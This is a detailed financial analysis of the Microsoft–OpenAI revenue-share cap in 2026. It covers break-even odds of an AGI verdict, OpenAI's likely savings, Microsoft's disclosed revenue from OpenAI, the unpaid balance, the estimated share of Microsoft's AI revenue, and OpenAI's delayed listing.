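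Nadella told investors that AGI would not arrive "anytime soon," which suggests that Microsoft considered early AGI unlikely. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, Microsoft gave up about $53 billion in expected payments on the fast path.

Microsoft may also have doubted that OpenAI would meet its revenue goals. If sales stay at $50 billion a year, the new terms are better for Microsoft if the yearly chance of a verdict was above about 7%. On the slow path, any chance of a verdict makes the new terms better, because Microsoft collects the same $35 billion as before and can no longer lose it.

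However, a low chance of AGI may be unrealistic if OpenAI's sales follow the fast path. The top left figure in the table, $135 billion, assumes that sales grow twentyfold in five years without OpenAI's technology ever meeting the contract's definition of AGI.

The break-even chance also depends on when a verdict could have come. If none had been possible before 2027, Microsoft would have been certain of its $7 billion for 2026, and the break-even chance on the fast path would rise from 30% to about 41% a year. A chance that grows over time has a similar effect. If the chance of a verdict started at 10% in 2026 and rose by ten points a year to 50% in 2030, the old payments would have been worth about $48 billion.

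Discounting instead lowers the break-even chance, because on the fast path Microsoft collects all its capped payments by 2028. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the chance falls from 30% to about 28%.

The contract's definition of AGI could matter more than any of these adjustments. If the reported $100 billion profit test still applied, a verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have been hard to obtain before 2030, because OpenAI did not expect to generate cash until then. In that case, the old payments to Microsoft would have been safer than a 30% risk suggests, so the cap would be a bigger loss for the company.

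### What Microsoft gets back as a shareholder

As a shareholder, Microsoft recovers some of what it loses to the cap. OpenAI has probably diluted Microsoft's 27% stake a little since March 2026 by selling new shares, so the calculations below use 25%.

If OpenAI saves $97 billion, a quarter of that, about $24 billion, in effect belongs to Microsoft, so Microsoft's net loss is about $73 billion before tax. If OpenAI's sales stay at $50 billion a year and it saves $9 billion, Microsoft's net loss is about $7 billion.

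The stake makes the cap less costly for Microsoft to accept than it would be for a supplier that owned no shares. It reduces Microsoft's gains and losses by the same proportion, so it does not change the break-even chance of an AGI verdict.

The $24 billion is also worth less to Microsoft than the same amount in revenue-share payments. Microsoft receives those payments in cash, but as a shareholder it benefits from a saving at OpenAI only if OpenAI keeps the money or invests it well. OpenAI is more likely to spend it on computing. Some of that spending would go to Azure, but OpenAI has already promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so the saving may do more to help it pay for those services than to increase its orders.

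### Testing the $97 billion

The $97 billion figure is arithmetically correct, but it depends heavily on OpenAI's revenue goals, which have changed quickly. Fortune reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for about $200 billion in revenue in 2030. Three months later, the forecast was more than $280 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*).

Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that OpenAI also raised its five-year revenue outlook by about 27% that February. If the $135 billion comes from the higher outlook, as the timing suggests, the earlier one would have produced payments of about $106 billion and a saving of $68 billion. The other $29 billion of the saving would then come only from the increase in OpenAI's forecast.

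Rolfes gives a range of $108 billion to $135 billion for payments without a cap, which means the cap would save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. The lower end is close to what the earlier outlook implies, so the two ends may reflect two versions of OpenAI's own forecast. If so, neither covers the case in which the company misses its goals.

Other estimates in the same note imply a much smaller saving. Rolfes cites a projection of roughly $62 billion in revenue for 2028 and appears to think OpenAI's first-quarter results point to between $90 billion and $120 billion in 2030. If OpenAI meets its 2026 target of about $30 billion and revenue grows steadily between these figures, the cap would save $22 billion to $30 billion (calculated). OpenAI would reach the cap in the second half of 2029, although Rolfes puts the date at around 2028. To reach it by the end of 2028 with revenue of $62 billion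 that year, OpenAI would need $98 billion in 2027.

The $97 billion estimate also depends on OpenAI owing a share of everything it sells, including newer businesses such as advertising and hardware. Rolfes reports that OpenAI projects $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. If advertising is exempt, OpenAI would have owed $20 billion less for that year even without a cap, so the cap would save it $20 billion less.

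OpenAI had not planned to pay the full 20%. In 2025 it was telling shareholders that the rate would fall to about 8% by 2030, according to a projection reported by The Information. If the rate had fallen in equal steps, OpenAI would have owed about $73 billion on the fast path, and a $38 billion cap would save it about $35 billion (calculated). However, the October agreement kept the rate at 20%, so $135 billion is the better measure of what the contract required.

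Sacra says the old payments would have run to 2032, but the evidence for that date is weak. If the date is right, OpenAI's saving would be $104 billion larger, because it would have owed that much on two more years of sales at $260 billion a year.

The saving is also smaller in present value because most of it comes in 2029 and 2030. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $97 billion is worth about $70 billion in 2026. Subtracting the $4 billion to $7 billion that OpenAI lost when Microsoft's payments ended would reduce the saving slightly further.

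The largest uncertainty is still OpenAI's revenue. The cap would save OpenAI $9 billion if revenue doesn't grow after 2026, and $97 billion if the company meets its goals. Sales figures from late 2026 fit a saving in the low tens of billions better than one of $97 billion, because OpenAI was already missing its internal projections for the quarter. Another quarter like the third, when revenue rose by nearly 50%, would be a good reason to raise that estimate.

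### Is the payment now a fixed cost?

Business Chief describes the cap as turning an open-ended expense into a "fixed and predictable cost". The cost is fixed only if OpenAI is sure to reach the cap. In that case, an extra $100 of sales in 2027 brings forward $20 that OpenAI would have paid anyway, and the total stays at $38 billion. If OpenAI ends up below the cap, the same sale adds $20 to its total bill, as it did before April.

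The effective rate also depends on OpenAI's sales. On the fast path, $38 billion is 5.6% of sales over the five years. If sales stay flat at $50 billion a year from 2027, the rate is about 16%. On the slow path, OpenAI pays the full 20%.

This may explain why Rolfes estimates in the PitchBook note that, because of the cap, Microsoft's share cost OpenAI only about 5% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or $0.3 billion, instead of about $1.1 billion at the full rate. An average over all the years through 2030 would give roughly 5% if OpenAI met its goals. But the companies kept the percentage unchanged and announced the cap four weeks after the quarter ended, so $1.1 billion is the better estimate of what OpenAI owed for that quarter.

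### How much OpenAI's finances depend on the cap

Rolfes considers the cap OpenAI's most important financial event before it goes public. In the note, Rolfes calls it "the only variable" that makes positive free cash flow possible, meaning money left over after running costs and investments.

OpenAI's own forecasts cast doubt on this. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, a summary of a February 2026 report by The Information, says that OpenAI already expected to become cash-flow positive in 2030. The companies announced a cap two months later. OpenAI may have assumed that it would negotiate lower payments, but there is no sign of that assumption, and it was still projecting large revenue-share payments for 2026 and 2027.

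The cap also saves OpenAI no cash through 2027, because OpenAI doesn't reach it by then on any of the revenue paths above. OpenAI expected to use up $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. It has to raise that $82 billion from investors or lenders, and the cap can help only by making them more willing to provide it. The Information wrote in May that the cap could strengthen OpenAI's long-term case to investors, according to Palyekar.

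OpenAI would have been unprofitable in the first quarter of 2026 even without the revenue share. By Rolfes's figures, it had an adjusted operating loss of nearly $7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. Without a $1.1 billion payment to Microsoft, the loss would have been about $5.8 billion (calculated). Computing was a much larger expense, at 67% of revenue, excluding research costs.

Rolfes's analysis also treats computing costs as central. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 33%. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI would need a margin of 54% to break even at about $30 billion in revenue, or 42% at $100 billion. The note assumes that the cap exists, yet in its base case OpenAI doesn't generate cash at any revenue level with a 33% margin, so the cap alone cannot be enough.

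The cap could still make a large difference. Once OpenAI reaches it, the company would keep another 20 cents of every dollar it earns, or $20 billion a year at $100 billion in revenue. If the 33% margin is calculated after subtracting Microsoft's share, as standard US accounting would suggest, reaching the cap would raise the margin to 53% with no other change. Rolfes lists the share as a separate expense, so in the note the benefit would appear further down the accounts.

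On the fast path, the cap saves OpenAI $52 billion in 2030 alone. That could decide whether OpenAI generates cash that year if its computing costs are higher than it forecast. But it saves that much only if its sales have grown to $260 billion. If sales grow slowly, OpenAI needs the money more and saves much less, so the cap is poor protection against weak sales, the main danger to its finances.

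Rolfes is also concerned that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed, and treats OpenAI's future profits as dependent on a new contract with Microsoft. But Microsoft wrote in the announcement that the payments continue "through 2030", which most naturally means that they then stop. OpenAI would need to negotiate new prices for computing, but it would owe no further revenue share unless it agreed to one.

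## What the accounts showed from June to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026, outsiders could estimate OpenAI's payments only from leaks and unnamed sources. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, published in late July, puts its revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the year to June 30, 2026, "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments". Microsoft did not say how much of the total was revenue share. It also reported that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June.

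OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, much more than the previous figure and about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to the quarterly filing cited by Bishop. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

### Why Microsoft had to disclose the figures

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 25% on June 30, down from about 27% three months earlier. The 25% is "on an as-converted basis", meaning it is calculated as if Microsoft had already exchanged any securities it could convert into ordinary shares.

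Under US accounting rules, an investor with 20% or more of a company's voting shares is presumed to have significant influence over it and normally uses the equity method. The investor then records its share of the company's gains and losses in its own results. Microsoft uses this method for OpenAI, which makes OpenAI a related party.

Companies with such close ties may not bargain as unrelated companies would, so the rules require them to disclose material dealings with each other and any balances still owed.

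Microsoft gave one revenue figure for all its commercial dealings with OpenAI. In the same note, it gave no figure for its payments to OpenAI, although these still included a revenue share for the first ten months of the financial year.

These disclosures could end if Microsoft's stake becomes small enough. OpenAI would have to increase its share count by a quarter to dilute Microsoft from 25% to 20% (calculated). Even below 20%, the disclosures might continue, because that is only the threshold for presuming significant influence, and Microsoft could have such influence in other ways.

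Microsoft's gains on its OpenAI shares are separate from the $24.1 billion. Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investments in the year to June, mainly because of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The net gain in the September quarter was only $207 million, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

### The revenue share inside the $24.1 billion

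OpenAI's cloud bills can rise or fall independently of its sales, so the revenue share can't be worked out from the combined figure alone. Estimating it requires OpenAI's own sales for the same twelve months. OpenAI's leaked accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, and press reports put the first half at $4.3 billion, which leaves about $8.8 billion for July to December. Adding the reported $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second gives $21.2 billion.

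Other reports support two parts of this total. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* is consistent with the $5.7 billion for that quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was almost three times higher than a year earlier, which implies about $3.4 billion for July to September 2025. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 would then be about $5.4 billion, slightly below the next quarter's.

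The table applies the reported 20% rate to these sales. It treats the rest of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI as mainly Azure computing.

| | Year to June 30, 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $21.2 billion (calculated from leaked and reported figures) | $10 billion (reported) |
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI (disclosed) | $24.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue share at 20% (calculated) | $4.2 billion | $2 billion |
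| Remainder, mainly Azure (calculated) | $19.9 billion | $8 billion |
| Revenue share as a portion of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI (calculated) | 18% | 20% |

In the September quarter, OpenAI took in about $10 billion from its customers, and Microsoft charged OpenAI about the same amount. Excluding the revenue share, Microsoft's charges equaled about 80% of OpenAI's revenue.

The estimate assumes that OpenAI owes 20% on everything it sells. If it owed only the 10.6% implied by the leaked payments for early 2025, the revenue share would be $2.2 billion for the year and $1.1 billion for the September quarter. The higher estimates are more likely because the leaked payments may have been net amounts.

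The table assumes that Microsoft records the revenue share in the quarter when OpenAI makes the sale. If Microsoft recorded it one quarter later, the amounts would be about $3.4 billion for the year and $1.3 billion for the September quarter.

The remainder is probably almost all computing. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* lists OpenAI's payments to Microsoft as computing power, model development costs and the revenue share. Developing a model mostly means renting servers to train it, so the first two largely overlap. OpenAI may also buy ordinary Microsoft software, but that would be a small part of $19.9 billion.

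This estimate is consistent with the $14.6 billion that remains for computing in OpenAI's 2025 accounts after subtracting a 20% revenue share. The remainder in the table is 36% larger and covers a period six months later, when OpenAI was using more computing.

The September quarter is easier to interpret than any earlier period because Microsoft no longer owed OpenAI a revenue share. The net and gross revenue-share figures are therefore the same, apart from any old debts still being settled. If a future leak shows OpenAI owing much less than $2 billion for that quarter, exempt sales or a rate below 20% would be more likely explanations than netting.

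### Why the split matters

Microsoft has to pay for the servers it rents out, so the revenue share matters more to its profit than to its revenue. If Microsoft kept 30 cents of each dollar of computing revenue after costs (an invented margin), it would make about $6 billion on the $19.9 billion of computing and $4.2 billion on the revenue share. The revenue share would then be 18% of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI but 41% of its profit from OpenAI.

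When OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft's profit will fall by a larger percentage than its revenue. Without the $2 billion revenue share, Microsoft's total revenue in the September quarter would have been about 2% lower. Its operating income, which Xinhua gives as $45.92 billion, would have been about 4% lower (calculated).

Computing is still the larger business. If Microsoft counts all of it under Azure, the $8 billion a quarter would equal 24% of Azure's $33.17 billion in revenue. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), a French report on the disclosure, noted that details of the revenue were still unclear and mentioned OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. At the September quarter's pace, OpenAI would take almost eight years to buy that much.

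### The $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed

OpenAI's debt to Microsoft rose by more than 60% in the first half of 2026. It owed about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to its leaked accounts.

This may be ordinary trade credit, since businesses often pay suppliers one to three months after receiving a bill. The $6.0 billion is a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the year, or three months at the average rate. OpenAI was buying more by June than at the start of the year, so the balance probably covered less than three months of its recent bills.

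But the balance could also include revenue share that OpenAI had postponed under the October 2025 terms. At 20%, the share on sales from October 2025 to June 2026 was about $3.6 billion. If OpenAI had paid none of that and was 45 days behind on its computing bills, it would have owed about $6 billion in total (calculated). Both explanations fit, and Microsoft did not break down the balance.

In either case, Microsoft is lending to OpenAI as well as investing in it. The unpaid $6.0 billion was about half of the $11.9 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI by June 30. If OpenAI ran short of cash, Microsoft could lose money on unpaid bills as well as on its shares.

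### Does OpenAI supply 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue?

In August 2026 Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June, and "likely about 70%". Microsoft has not confirmed the estimate. It disclosed what it earned from OpenAI, but not its total AI sales for the year.

The closest official figure is from April, when Nadella said on Microsoft's earnings call that the company's AI business had passed $37 billion in annualized revenue, up 123% from a year earlier. Microsoft did not update the figure in July, according to the TMTPost news item *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI*.

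An annualized figure takes sales over a short period and projects them over a full year. In a fast-growing business, it is higher than sales over the past twelve months. For example, OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the September quarter equals $40 billion a year, but its annualized revenue at the end of that quarter was $50 billion, because September was much stronger than July.

Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft's AI business had actual sales of about $34 billion over the twelve months, assuming that it kept growing at 123% a year. Zitron quotes this method in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 71% of that estimate. Dividing by the $37 billion instead gives 65%, but the $37 billion is a projection, while the $24.1 billion is a year of actual sales.

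The $34 billion depends on how Microsoft calculates its annualized figure. With steady growth at that rate, sales for the year would be about $34 billion if Microsoft multiplied the March quarter by four, or $32 billion if it multiplied the month of March by twelve. OpenAI's portion would be 70% in the first case and 75% in the second (calculated).

A bigger uncertainty is what Microsoft counts as AI revenue. If it leaves the revenue share out of its AI total, only the $19.9 billion of computing should be compared with the $34 billion, which gives 58%. This would still fit the more cautious part of Bloomberg's estimate, which The Next Web used when it put OpenAI at more than half of Microsoft's AI sales. A range of 58% to 75% is easier to defend than a single figure of 70%.

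The estimate also counts OpenAI only as a customer. When another company buys an OpenAI model through Azure, the sale falls in the other 30%, even though it depends on OpenAI's technology. The 70% figure therefore understates how much Microsoft's AI business relies on OpenAI.

Zitron considers 70% or more reasonable and concludes that Microsoft's capital spending, which the article puts at $261.3 billion since the start of 2022, has propped up a single client. That conclusion goes too far, because Microsoft's data centers also serve a cloud business with $214.4 billion in revenue for the year, of which OpenAI supplied at most 11% (calculated). Microsoft's growing dependence on one unprofitable customer is still a risk. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's total revenue rose from about 7% in the year to June to 11% in the September quarter.

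### From $30 billion to about $50 billion

Microsoft's disclosures show that it earned a total of $34.1 billion from OpenAI over fifteen months. The best earlier estimate of its income from the partnership was The Information's figure of more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, which also included Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models.

The two sums overlap in the second half of 2025, so adding them together would count some revenue twice. OpenAI's accounts show expenses to Microsoft of $17.2 billion in all of 2025. If the two companies recorded their dealings at the same time, at least $6.9 billion of the $24.1 billion must have come in the first half of 2026. Adding this and the $10 billion from the September quarter to The Information's estimate gives at least $47 billion since the start of 2023. The total is probably above $50 billion, because some of OpenAI's 2025 expenses fell in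 the first half of that year.

This is revenue before the cost of the servers, not a return on Microsoft's investment.

### OpenAI's 2026 results

OpenAI has not published accounts for 2026, so the public knows its results through reports of what it told investors. The Information attributed the jump in third-quarter revenue, which followed a period of slower growth, to demand for newer models and business products. Losses also grew, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

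At a 20% share, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $4.5 billion on its sales in the first nine months of 2026. That is about 12% of the reported cap, if the cap covers sales from January 1. If revenue continues at an annual rate of $50 billion through December, the full-year share will be about $7 billion (calculated).

That makes an earlier OpenAI forecast, also reported by Sacra, look low. The forecast was just over $13 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, which leaves about $6 billion for 2027. Unless OpenAI expected to postpone some payments, that would cover a 20% share of only $30 billion in sales.

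Reports of annualized revenue are a weaker basis for such estimates. In September, the press reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $68 billion. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026) corrected this to $50 billion and reported that OpenAI expected a 40% rise by the end of the year. The correction lowers the implied revenue share by $3.6 billion a year. The expected rise had not happened by the end of November.

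### The delayed share listing

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing. In a confidential filing, a company sends a draft of its prospectus to the US securities regulator, which reviews it in private. The company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December. The Straits Times reported that the company had delayed any listing until 2027 and was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 25% stake would be worth about $313 billion at that valuation (calculated). In October 2025, the companies valued Microsoft's stake at $135 billion.

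A prospectus would probably settle several of the open questions about the revenue share. US rules require a company going public to describe its significant dealings with any shareholder that owns more than 5% and file its most important contracts. If OpenAI lists in the spring of 2027 or later, it would normally have to include audited accounts for 2026, the year the cap was introduced.

Some terms could still stay secret, because companies can ask to keep parts of a contract private if the details are not material to investors and would normally be confidential. Amazon and OpenAI have already redacted the conditions on Amazon's investment. The cap would be harder to keep secret because it could change OpenAI's costs by tens of billions of dollars.

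The companies had announced no further change to the revenue share by early December. Microsoft said in its annual report that it "will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments", but its summary of the partnership mentioned neither the percentage nor the cap.
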